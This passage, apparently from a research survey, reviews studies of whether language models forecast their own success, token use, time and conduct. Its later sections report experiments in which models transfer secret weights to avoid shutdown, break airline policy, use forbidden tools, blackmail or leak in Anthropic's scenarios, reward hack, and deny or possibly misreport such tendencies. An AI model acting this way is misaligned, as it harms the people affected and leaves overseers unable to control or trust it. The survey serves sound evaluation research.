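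Before the last switch, the correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 in every combination of model and question set. It rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 within five steps after the switch, and the pattern was the same for easy and hard questions. Path switching is a plausible cause, but the agent has also seen more evidence by then because steps after the last switch are nearer the end of the attempt. Comparing attempts with and without switches at the same stage would help separate the two explanations.

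An AUROC of 0.85 at the end is much higher than the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for finished code. One likely reason is that the agent can check a proposed answer to a search question against each clue, whereas code that looks right may fail a test the agent has not seen. Li and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish and then using its final confidence to decide whether to start again, because this worked better in their experiments than intervening partway through.

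### Whether a fresh copy is predicting itself

In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the forecasting agent used the same model as the agent that did the task, but did not do the task itself. Whether this counts as self-prediction depends on when the forecast is made.

Before the work starts, the difference matters little. A language model has no record of earlier conversations unless its harness supplies one, so no version of the agent has more experience than the fresh copy. The copy is predicting what the same model will do with other instructions and tools, much as in the two-conversation tests of short answers, and it needs a description of those instructions and tools.

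Once the work is under way, the fresh copy is closer to a reviewer, because it is told to assess a record of the attempt, while the working agent sees the same events and is told to continue. Barkan and colleagues avoided this mismatch by asking the working agent itself. But each estimate then stays in the agent's context and may influence its next step, so the forecast can affect the outcome.

A model's forecast of its own success may not contain information specific to that model. When Kaddour and colleagues counted any estimate above 50% as a forecast of success, their three models gave the same forecast on 87% of tasks before starting work, and only 13% of those shared forecasts were correct. The models mostly agreed because all of them expected to succeed. A useful control would be cross-prediction, in which each model also forecasts the others' success.

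The researchers ran a small comparison of this kind on finished code, using 25 tasks. GPT gave its own solutions an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, which the researchers describe as self-preference. But Gemini also rated GPT's solutions higher, giving them 91% and its own 72%. GPT did solve more of the full set of tasks, so part of its preference for its own code may have been justified.

### Looking for bugs, and rescaling the estimates

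In all three models, AUROC was 2 to 9 points lower when the forecasting agents had seen the finished code than when they forecast before the work, although none of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code distracts the agent from how hard the task is. On one task involving a browser's dark mode, the agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the solution depended on a setting whose exact name it could not look up. After reading the patch, it gave 82% because the code seemed sound, but the patch failed.

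Asking the agent to find bugs before giving its estimate made it less confident. On a task from the Open Library project, a reviewer gave a one-line change an 85% chance of success. The agent asked to find bugs noticed that a later function would still leave out the new field. It gave the change a 25% chance, and the change failed. Over all tasks, calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Each review cost roughly twice as much, rising from \$0.23 to \$0.52.

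For GPT, the bug hunt lowered estimates by 11 points on successful attempts and 12 points on failed ones, so it did little more than subtract a constant. Platt scaling, the S-shaped correction, needs no second review and reduced GPT's calibration error much further, to 0.01. That figure is probably too optimistic for new tasks, because the success rate in a fresh sample of 100 would typically differ by about five points by chance.

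Rescaling cannot create discrimination, because tasks that had the same estimate before rescaling still have the same estimate afterwards. Gemini's forecasts before starting the tasks averaged 99%. Platt scaling could change nearly all of them to about 22%, which would be well calibrated, but a user still could not use them to decide which tasks to give Gemini.

A bug hunt can add information if the agent finds real faults. It lowered Gemini's estimates by 18 points on failed attempts and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. A useful bug hunt should lower estimates more on failed attempts, as happened here, but Gemini had only 22 successes and Claude 27, so chance could explain the difference ($p = 0.18$ for Gemini and $p = 0.09$ for Claude).

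*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a similar view about agents that decide when to ask the user a question. The paper compared three methods and found that stated confidence exceeded the success rate under all of them. It treats the confidence scores as useful for ranking, but as probabilities only after recalibration.

### Training an agent on its own outcomes

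Training can make an agent's estimates more informative. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at each step how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. Part of the reward was one minus the squared difference between the stated confidence and the eventual outcome. The tasks were text-based household chores (ALFWorld), text adventures (TextWorld) and simulated online shopping (WebShop).

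On recorded attempts, training raised AUROC from 0.52 to 0.68 for the chores, from 0.58 to 0.72 for the adventures and from 0.46 to 0.85 for the shopping. These scores pool all steps from all attempts. A simple rule based only on the step number and the length of the agent's output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, so the trained model beat it only on shopping. After Hathidara removed the part of the confidence that this rule could explain, the trained model's AUROC was still 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained model's was close to chance.

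An agent's confidence can rank attempts correctly because it reflects how hard each task is for the agent, or because it reflects how well the particular attempt is going. A forecast made before the work can capture only the differences between tasks, because nobody can predict how attempts at the same task will differ until they begin to diverge. The differences between attempts can be large. In the terminal experiments, Qwen3.5-9B solved 85% of the TBLite tasks at least once in 32 attempts but succeeded in only 42% of all attempts, so many of its failures were on tasks it could sometimes complete.

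Hathidara found that training mainly helped the agent recognise, from its first step, which tasks it would probably fail. The agent was much worse at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task, although it showed some early sign of this ability in the text adventures. When the agent trained while acting in ALFWorld, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, but AUROC over the first three steps rose by only 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the reward. Each version of this training ran only once, on a small, fairly old model, so the results may not carry over to current coding agents.

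### Forecasts of tokens

Even a task that an agent is certain to complete may cost more than it is worth. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to forecast how many tokens they would use on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each agent could explore the code and run preliminary commands before estimating. The researchers compared the estimates with the average number of tokens used over four real attempts.

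The highest correlation between forecast and actual token use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. A correlation of that size accounts for about 15% of the variation between tasks. All the models underestimated their use, especially of input tokens (the text a model reads). For Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, making the forecast cost more than twice as much as doing the task. GPT-5.2 made forecasts of moderate quality for less than 6% of the task's cost.

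Input is hard to forecast because an agent rereads its growing record at every call. If it starts with $L$ tokens of context and adds $g$ tokens per call, then over $n$ calls it reads

$$nL + g\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

If an agent's input starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 with each call, 20 calls use 480,000 input tokens in total and 40 calls use 1.76 million. An agent that expected 20 calls but needed 40 would underestimate its input by a factor of nearly four. Some variation in token use also can't be predicted before the task starts. Among the four attempts at a problem, the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times the lowest.

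An outside predictor can learn from records of past attempts. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) trained one on records from six agent models and compared its forecasts of token use with the agents' own. On SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5.4, the predictor's average error before the start was 144,000 tokens, compared with 152,000 for the agent. The predictor had records of other tasks, while the agent could inspect the task's files. During the work, the predictor was much more accurate, with an average error of 80,000 tokens compared with the agent's 126,000.

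The agents were also overconfident about how many tokens they would use. Before starting, they gave ranges meant to contain the actual total 90% of the time, but the ranges contained it only 53% of the time. The outside predictor's ranges contained it 82% of the time.

### Forecasts of time

Agents' estimates of time can err in the other direction. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) found that models' estimates before multi-step tasks were five to ten times too long. This may be because models learn how long tasks take from text about people, who work more slowly. There is much less text about how many tokens an agent uses, so learning from text would not inflate token forecasts in the same way.

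*AgentTime* (2026) tests this idea by asking how long a task will take if it is done by "you", by a frontier AI agent or by a skilled human. Changing who would do the task affected the estimate much more than rewording the question, so the models were not simply giving a human duration in every case. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both predicted that they would be about ten times faster than a skilled human on long tasks, but no faster on short ones. When they explained the estimates for their own runs, they listed the technical steps and never mentioned being AI agents.

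*AgentTime* describes an earlier study in which forecasts by Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were closer to the actual duration on longer tasks. Duration also depends on how fast the provider's servers run, which the model cannot observe unless its harness reports the time, so an agent could correctly predict every step it will take and still misjudge how long those steps will last.

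## Tests that use choices in place of stated forecasts

When a model says it has a 70% chance of success, that figure may guide what it does, or the model may only be imitating how people answer such questions. Animal researchers cannot ask their subjects for a forecast, so they set up choices that turn out well only if the animal can judge or anticipate its own behaviour. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) describes two kinds of animal test. In one, the animal faces memory or perception problems of varying difficulty and can skip those it is unsure about. In the other, it picks a tool or stores food that it will need later.

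Ackerman adapted these ideas into two text games for 17 language models released between February 2024 and August 2025, and presented the results at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026.

### Passing a question to a teammate

In the Delegate Game, a model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate. The team's goal is to get as many questions right as possible. The prompt begins with a record of 50 earlier questions that shows how often the teammate was right. If the teammate is right 60% of the time, the model should answer only when its own chance of being right is above 60%.

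The questions came from GPQA (447 graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions) and SimpleQA (500 short factual questions). Ackerman also rewrote each set in the other's format, making four sets. In a separate baseline test, each model answered the questions without a teammate, so Ackerman could check whether it later kept the ones it could answer.

A model could do well at this game by passing on any question that looks hard. To control for this, Ackerman used partial correlation, which measures how closely two things go together once their shared connection with a third is removed. With a single control $z$, the partial correlation between the decision to answer $x$ and baseline correctness $y$ is

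$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

If the decision and correctness have a correlation of 0.40, and each has a correlation of 0.50 with how easy the question looks, the partial correlation controlling for apparent ease is 0.20. Ackerman's controls included the question's subject, its length, its share of non-letter characters and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty. For models with available token probabilities, Ackerman also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

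With these controls, the highest partial correlation between decisions and correctness was 0.3. As a rough illustration, suppose a model and its teammate each get half the questions right, and the model keeps half the questions. With a correlation of 0.3, it would keep 65% of the questions it would get right and 35% of those it would get wrong. The team would score 57.5%, compared with 50% for either player alone and 75% if the model kept exactly the questions it would get right.

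A model can be confident in a wrong answer, so correctness is a crude measure of confidence. Ackerman also used the entropy of the model's baseline answer probabilities, which is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when the options are equally likely. The strongest partial correlation between entropy and delegation was nearly 0.5. Newer models generally did better on both measures, but few did well on all four sets of questions.

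None of the controls measures how hard a question is for language models in general. Adding the other 16 models' results on the same question as a control would measure this and bring the game closer to a test of privileged access.

Ackerman also asked the models directly how confident they were. In most cases, their decisions in the game followed entropy more closely, and superficial signs of difficulty less closely, than their stated confidence did. These models' choices were therefore usually a better guide to their underlying uncertainty than their stated confidence.

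### A habit of answering or delegating

The choices also reflected tendencies that have little to do with self-knowledge. Some models rarely passed a question to the teammate, even when the teammate's record was perfect. GPT-5, tested without reasoning, was the most extreme case, and the other OpenAI models also nearly always favoured answering themselves. If a model answers every question, its choices don't show which ones it is sure of.

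Grok 3, by contrast, tended to pass questions to its teammate, even one who had got only 5 of 50 right. In some of the same replies, it volunteered what it would have answered. On SimpleQA, that answer often matched the one it had given in the baseline test. In these cases, the model's replies showed knowledge of its own answers that was not evident from its choices.

Several models also misjudged the questions, delegating more often when the answer was a number even though they did better than average on those. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes invented a score for itself on the earlier questions, 22% in one case and 64% in another, apparently to fit the decision it was about to make.

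Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the teammate well enough for the team to beat the better of its two players. It gained 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In the large majority of cases, the team did substantially worse than its better player alone.

Some of the success might also come from token probabilities alone, without the model assessing its confidence. The model replies with either an answer or a symbol for delegating, and when it is confident, the answer's token may simply be more probable than the symbol. Ackerman tested this explanation with a version in which the model decides only whether to answer or delegate, and found that models could do just as well.

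### Avoiding an answer the model cannot see

The Delegate Game tests whether a model can predict that its answer will be right, while the Second Chance Game tests whether it can predict the answer itself. In the Second Chance Game, the model is given a question from the baseline test, told that its previous answer was wrong, and asked for a different one, without being shown the previous answer. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have said and avoid it.

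A small change in the prompt can change an answer by itself, so Ackerman ran a neutral version in which the prompt says that the response "was lost in transmission" and asks the model to choose again. If $c$ is the share of answers that change in the game and $c_0$ the share that change in the neutral version, the score is

$$\text{normalised lift}=\frac{c-c_0}{1-c_0}$$

A model that changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game scores 0.5. The highest score any model got was about 0.5, and most scores were much lower.

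Picking one of four options at random would change the answer 75% of the time, more often than any of the models did. A high change rate is therefore poor evidence of self-prediction unless other strategies can be ruled out. Ackerman checked three of them on 12 model configurations that return token probabilities:

- A model that guesses at random should be right no more often than chance on the questions it first got wrong. Nearly all the models did better than that.
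- A model that picks implausible options should not favour the option it had ranked second in the baseline test. Most models did favour it.
- A model that adds noise to its decision should spread its probabilities more widely than before. Several models did.

Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini raised their change rates on both multiple-choice sets in a way that none of the three strategies could explain.

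The models also changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain. This is hard to explain by self-prediction, because a model should find it easiest to anticipate an answer it was sure of, and so be most likely to avoid it.

This may be a matter of compliance. The model is told that its earlier answer was wrong even when it was right, and in that case it can comply only by giving an answer it considers false. A model asked for the capital of Australia could predict perfectly that it would answer "Canberra" and still repeat it, because it weighs the answer more heavily than the feedback. Giving the model an arbitrary reason to avoid its earlier choice, without claiming that the choice was wrong, would reduce this conflict.

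The game also needs a cross-prediction control, in which a model tries to avoid another model's unseen answer. If it does this as well as it avoids its own, it might just be avoiding whatever most models would say.

### Nine contracts

Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in sequence. A model that accepted a contract earned \$1 if its code passed the tests and lost \$1 if it failed. The model stated its chance of success and its decision in the same reply, so the two can be compared. Its earlier decisions and results stayed in the conversation.

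Half the contracts were solvable. The researchers took the solvable tasks from 271 that every model in the original group had completed, and the others from 193 that every model had failed. They used all 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks over nine offers. (They replaced some tasks for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after they had built the set.) If a model accepts a share $a_S$ of the solvable contracts and $a_F$ of the others, its expected profit per offer is

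$$\mathbb{E}[\text{profit}]=\tfrac12\,(a_S-a_F)$$

Accepting everything or nothing earns zero on average, and perfect choices earn 50 cents per offer.

All the models were overconfident throughout. After eight offers, half of them unsolvable on average, they still predicted success more than half the time. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates somewhat but became much more selective, accepting about half the contracts by the fifth offer. Its profits rose, although its discrimination (AUROC) did not improve.

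A model can profit in this way just by raising its standard for accepting. Suppose its estimates for solvable and unsolvable tasks follow bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.71. If it accepts 98% of the solvable contracts and 90% of the others, it earns 4 cents per offer. With the same estimates and a higher cut-off, it might accept 66% of the solvable contracts and 34% of the others, and earn 16 cents per offer. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable with only slight gains in AUROC. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

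Profit may also reflect a good sense of how hard tasks are for language models in general, because the original models had all solved one group of tasks and all failed the other.

### Risk attitude

A model's decision to accept a contract depends on its estimated chance of success and its tolerance for risk. If the possible gain and loss are equal, a model that only maximizes average profit should accept any contract where it puts its chance of success above 50%. A risk-averse model would require a higher chance, so two models that both estimate 60% can make opposite choices.

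Barkan and colleagues tried to separate the two influences. They grouped the decisions by the model's running profit $w$ and found the cut-off $p_T(w)$ that best divided accepted from declined contracts. The cut-offs accounted for nearly all the decisions. A model should be indifferent at the cut-off, which gives an equation for $u$, the value it places on each level of profit:

$$p_T(w)\,u(w+1)+\big(1-p_T(w)\big)\,u(w-1)=u(w)$$

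If the cut-off is 70%, gaining a dollar is worth 43% (0.3/0.7) as much as avoiding the loss of one. The researchers found that all the models were risk-averse at every level of profit and their decisions were approximately rational given their stated estimates. On this account, the models chose badly because their estimates were too high.

The evidence for rationality is weaker than it first looks. The researchers count it in the models' favour that $u$ always rises with profit, but the equation guarantees this for any cut-off between 0 and 1:

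$$u(w+1)-u(w)=\frac{1-p_T(w)}{p_T(w)}\,\big(u(w)-u(w-1)\big)$$

Each step in $u$ is a positive multiple of the one before it, so if one step is positive, they all are. The evidence therefore comes from the models keeping to a cut-off, not from every step being positive. This evidence is weak for a model that accepts 95% of offers, because a cut-off of zero explains 95% of its decisions. Each model also wrote its estimate just before its decision, so it could have made the decision fit the estimate.

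The apparent risk aversion could also be a correction for overconfidence. If a model's stated estimates are 20 points too high and its choices correct for this, it would accept contracts only above a stated 70%, as would a risk-averse model with accurate estimates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's large drop in acceptances could therefore reflect risk aversion or a learned correction to its estimates. It could also come from following the prompt, which instructed models to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence and to "be more judicious in the future".

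Offering the same models bets with known odds would help to tell these apart. If a model declines a \$1 bet with a 60% chance of winning, decided by a random-number generator, its choice shows its attitude to risk, because the outcome doesn't depend on its abilities. The lowest chance of winning it accepts on such bets could then serve as the baseline for its choices about tasks.

Varying the stakes would narrow down the model's estimate of its chance of success. A risk-neutral model should accept a task with reward $R$ and penalty $L$ when that estimate is above $L/(R+L)$. If the reward is \$1 and the model accepts at a penalty of \$1 but declines at \$3, its estimate lies between 50% and 75%.

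### Whether self-knowledge changes decisions

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested on a larger scale whether models act on their self-knowledge. This single-author preprint from April 2026 covers 16 models and about 250,000 test instances. Most of the models are open-weight systems from 2024 and 2025, and the only leading closed model is Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The benchmark lets models express confidence by betting points on an answer, declining to answer, choosing between an easy and a hard question, handing the question to a tool or a person, or hedging in ordinary prose. The scoring rule strongly affects what a bet shows about confidence. A model stakes $k$ points, from 1 to 10, and wins or loses that number. If its chance of being right is $p$, its expected gain is $k(2p-1)$, so it should stake 10 whenever $p$ is above 50% and 1 whenever $p$ is below. A stake of 6 therefore reflects caution or habit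 as well as confidence. The model also bets after answering, so the bet is not fully a self-prediction.

The main experiment used 597 constructed agent tasks, each with two parts that needed different skills. Wang first identified the subjects in which each model scored below its own median. The outcome was the "confident failure rate", the share of task parts in those weak subjects that the model attempted alone and got wrong:

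| What the model received | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| No information about its scores | 60.0% |
| Its own scores by subject | 60.5% |
| Its scores and an instruction to act on them | 51.4% |
| Its scores, with outside software enforcing the decision | 14.3% |

Giving models their scores in the prompt made no significant difference. The models had the information and did not use it, so a model can fail a choice test without lacking self-knowledge. The instruction lowered the failure rate even though it added no information about the models' abilities, which means the test partly measures compliance.

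In the last row, the software made the decision instead of the models, so the large drop there is not evidence about the models' decisions. A task that the software hands to a helper cannot count as a confident failure, whether or not the model or the helper would get it right. The model would have completed 38.7% of the handed-over tasks correctly. A fairer measure is how often the whole system succeeded, which rose from 37.3% to 47.5% when the helper was right about half the time.

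A model can also reasonably attempt a task in a subject where it is weak. Under the cost rule given earlier, a model with a 39% chance of success should still attempt the task if review costs more than 61% as much as a mistake.

Other parts of the preprint also warrant caution. It gives the failure rate without any scores as 60.0% in the main analysis and 56.2% in the discussion, but the published figures for individual models average 65.5%. The "MIRROR gap" is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when betting and when answering freely, so it can't be negative and doesn't compare confidence with accuracy. Wang nevertheless takes a positive gap in every model as a sign of universal overconfidence.

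The "Knowing-Doing Index" has a more serious fault, which is that it rises when a model fails confidently more often. It equals the gap plus the confident failure rate, minus one, and Wang interprets negative values as a failure to act on self-knowledge. A model with an average gap of 0.17 that never failed confidently would score −0.83, worse than any of the 16 models tested. DeepSeek-V3, whose published failure rate is 100%, has the highest index.

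### Noticing that information is out of date

A model can also fail a choice test because it cannot turn what it knows into the right move. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, checked for this in a game played by 28 language models and ten people. The player watches others put objects into containers, sometimes leaves the room, and then has to say what a container holds. A correct answer earns one point. Before answering, the player can give up half a point to ask a teammate who knows.

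Without written reasoning, no model did notably better than chance at deciding when it needed to ask, while people did well. With reasoning, several recent models matched them. To test whether the models had trouble choosing a move, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew. The average score of the models tested, none of which used reasoning, rose from 53% to 92%, so they could choose correctly once they had this information. Six models also answered direct questions about the original stories. They were right 95% of the time about what the teammate knew but only 62% about what they knew themselves. Both their answers and their choices suggested that the models had trouble recognising what they did not know, although this concerns present ignorance rather than future behaviour.

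The penalty for asking still makes the score harder to interpret. Asking guarantees the player half a point, while answering from memory earns a full point if the object is still there. A player that thinks there is a 70% chance that nobody has moved the object should therefore answer from memory, even if it knows that its information may be out of date.

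## Stated conduct compared with observed conduct

People also ask models about their general conduct, such as whether they are cautious, honest or easily swayed. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) borrows two terms from economics to compare these answers with what models do. A model's stated preferences are the principles it gives in reply to general questions, and its revealed preferences are the patterns in its decisions in concrete scenarios.

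Only some stated preferences are self-predictions. "I would tell the customer about the mistake" is a forecast that a researcher can check, but "I value honesty" does not commit the model to any particular act. If a general statement fails to match the model's behaviour, it may have been too vague to predict that behaviour.

### When questionnaire answers predict behaviour

Researchers have often given models the Big Five questionnaire, which measures five broad traits of human personality, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found that the traits models reported did not reliably predict their behaviour.

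The questionnaire could be at fault, since even in people, Big Five traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour at more than about 0.20. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares it with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, according to which attitudes, social pressure and a sense of control shape a person's intention, which then leads to the act. These questions name the act and the setting, for example by asking whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in this card game. In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

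The researchers tested 11 models on four tasks: a card game about risk, a test of conformity, an honesty task about stating and revising confidence, and an implicit association test, which measures stereotyped pairings. They ran each model under 54 conditions that varied the temperature, the random seed, the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and the wording of the questionnaire. They correlated each model's questionnaire answers with its behaviour across those runs.

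A positive correlation means that a model acts more cautiously in the runs where it reports more caution. Like AUROC, correlation does not measure whether the reported and actual levels match, so a model could take far more risk than it reported in every run and still have a correlation of 0.9.

| Correlation | Honesty | Conformity | Card game | Implicit bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with behaviour, same conversation | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.22 | −0.59 |
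| Answers with behaviour, separate conversations | 0.53 | −0.07 | 0.12 | −0.66 |
| Answers in one set-up with answers in the other | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Behaviour in one set-up with behaviour in the other | 0.45 | −0.02 | 0.41 | 0.98 |

Big Five scores were much worse predictors of behaviour. Only three of the 88 combinations of model, task and trait gave a statistically significant correlation, fewer than the four or so expected by chance.

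Kocielnik and colleagues describe the average same-conversation result for the more specific questions, 0.40, as comparable to the human figure. That average excludes implicit bias, which would lower it to 0.25. They expected a negative correlation on the implicit bias task because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But a negative correlation is still a problem for anyone relying on the models' answers, because models tended to give the most stereotyped responses in the runs where they reported the firmest intention to avoid bias.

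The conformity result shows why the questionnaire and the behavioural test need separate conversations. The researchers found that models asked to evaluate a policy tend to adopt it, so a questionnaire left in the conversation can change the behaviour it is meant to predict. Across conditions, the conformity of Alibaba's Qwen 235B after the questionnaire correlated at −0.96 with its conformity without it, so the model conformed most after the questionnaire in the conditions where it otherwise conformed least. Random variation would pull this correlation towards zero, so the questionnaire probably changed the behaviour.

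Inconsistent answers or behaviour also limit how well any questionnaire can predict. In classical test theory, the correlation between two measures $x$ and $y$ cannot exceed a limit set by their reliabilities $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$, meaning how well each measure agrees with itself when repeated:

$$|r_{xy}| \le \sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

If the last two rows of the table are treated as rough reliabilities, the limit is about 0.60 for honesty and 0.31 for the card game. The observed 0.53 for honesty is close to its limit, while the observed 0.12 for the card game is well below its own. These limits are approximate because the last row also includes any effect the questionnaire had on behaviour.

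Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation between stated and observed conduct across separate conversations (0.65 and 0.66). Personas did not help the other nine. They made self-reports more stable between conversations but lowered the correlation for honesty from 0.53 to 0.38. A company that gives its assistant a cautious persona may therefore get more cautious self-descriptions without more cautious behaviour.

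Another possibility is that questionnaires written for people ask about the wrong traits. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 300 new items about habits that matter in chatbots, such as agreeing too readily or refusing too often. On the responsiveness scale, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with language-model judges' ratings of behaviour, but at only 0.18 with human ratings of the same texts. With 25 models, both figures are imprecise (the 95% interval for the second runs from about −0.2 to 0.5). Still, using only model judges would have made the self-reports look much more accurate than human ratings did.

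### Stated preferences and later choices

A stated preference predicts behaviour best when the later decision closely resembles the original question. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested five frontier models, which they do not name. They asked each model to choose between all pairs of 72 possible recipients of donations, and then measured its behaviour in separate queries:

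| Behaviour | Rank correlation with stated preference |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to support | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing a hypothetical \$100,000 | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing more often to advise on less-preferred recipients | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions to win money for a recipient | Positive in two models, negative in one, no clear relation in two |
| Agent tasks | No significant effect |

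The very high correlations for advice are unsurprising, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I support?" are almost the same question. The prompt also described the choice as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. The reading task is a stronger test of whether preferences affect effort. Its rank correlations between preference and accuracy reached 0.64 in one model, but rank correlations don't measure the size of an effect, and the differences in accuracy were small.

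*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also reports a gap between models' measured preferences and their behaviour, but leaves open whether models might pursue preferences in settings it did not test.

How closely a model's stated preferences appear to match its choices can depend on which answers the researcher allows. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let models give neutral answers when stating their preferences. This removed weak comparisons and substantially raised the correlation between stated preferences and forced choices in concrete scenarios. When the models could also stay neutral in the scenarios, many consistently did so, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

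Other studies have found that models choose less considerately than their statements suggest. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used three social dilemmas, games in which a player's own payoff conflicts with the common good. When the models were not given personas, their stated preferences suggested more concern for others and the environment than their choices did. Choices in one game helped predict choices in another.

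Asking a model which option is more harmful also reveals little about which one it will choose. In *ManagerBench* (2025), models had to choose between achieving an operational goal and avoiding harm. They rated the harmfulness of the options much as people did, but many still chose the harmful one.

### Asking an agent what it would do, then running it

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) includes a test that compares a model's stated preference with its action. The model's goal was to avoid ten minutes offline, which it could do by transferring secret model weights to an outsider. In each run, the researchers asked the model which outcome it preferred, then let it act. It chose the harmful outcome in 24 of 30 runs, and its action matched its answer in all 30.

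This agreement is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the model could see its answer when it acted. In some runs the researchers inserted the harmful answer, and in a published example the model then took the harmful action. A test of self-prediction would need to get the answer in one conversation and observe the action in another.

Blandfort and Pawar made that separation in nine behavioural tests, several of them involving agents. In one, an agent works for an airline under a policy of about 1,300 words while a simulated customer repeatedly demands something the policy forbids. The booking system does not enforce the policy, so the agent can break it. Another test puts an agent under growing pressure to use a forbidden tool. A third uses scenarios from Anthropic in which an agent can blackmail someone, leak information or let someone die.

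They studied six small or mid-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), running the frontier models both with and without reasoning. For each model they measured how often a behaviour occurred under different conditions, then correlated these rates with several kinds of prediction:

| Prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model describes itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
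| The same question about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model predicts itself from its own past rates | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 predicts the model from the same rates | 0.28 |
| The model predicts itself, given the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The same items, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

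More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. When a model was shown the test items, its answers correlated with its own behaviour at 0.27 and with other models' behaviour at 0.25. The best predictor in the table used no answers from the model, but it requires running other models on the same test, so it is not available for a situation that nobody can measure.

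A model can only show knowledge of itself where it differs from other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of a behaviour is specific to one model from $r_{\text{pool}}$, its correlation with the average behaviour of the others, and $c$, the noise ceiling for that correlation:

$$\text{model-specific share} = 1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

If a model's behaviour correlates with the others' at 0.6 and the noise ceiling is 0.9, the model-specific share is about 0.56. The researchers found a share of only about 0.04 for exam performance, where the models mostly do badly on the same subjects, so a failure to show self-knowledge there is weak evidence that a model lacks it. The share was about 0.97 on the airline tests, where there was much more model-specific behaviour to predict. But even the best-informed predictions there used only the opening of the interaction, so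 some of the failure may reflect the difficulty of forecasting a long exchange.

### Denial and its possible causes

Models also gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. For behaviours where a high rate is harmful, the rates they predicted for themselves from a description were 15 percentage points lower than those they predicted for AI agents in general. In the forbidden-tool test, every model gave the same denial under all conditions. In Anthropic's scenarios, self-predictions stayed close to 0% even when the prompt contained the full text of the scenario.

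Blandfort and Pawar suggest that asking a model "would you?" invites a statement of policy, while asking about AI agents in general invites an estimate of frequency. In one comparison, 72% of replies about "you" were exactly zero, against 49% of replies about agents in general. A reply of 0% may mean "I would not do that", which is more like a promise than a forecast. As a forecast, it is wrong if the model ever acts that way.

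Describing a bad behaviour more clearly made some models deny more strongly that they would do it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite first predicted that it would reward hack 75% of the time, which in this test meant choosing an answer it believed was wrong because that answer earned more points. When the question explained what the test measured, its prediction fell to zero.

The models might know their true rates and conceal them. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with a survey technique for embarrassing topics, in which the model reports how many behaviours on a list it would engage in without saying which ones. Comparing counts for lists with and without the sensitive item gives an estimate of its rate. These estimates had no correlation with behaviour (0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.10). This counts against simple concealment, but Blandfort and Pawar accept that their experiments cannot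 fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting.

The frontier models' self-reports were not detectably better than the smaller models'. On the four tests used for that comparison, the difference was 0.02 (interval −0.12 to 0.17), so a modest improvement remains possible.

### The same bias in people

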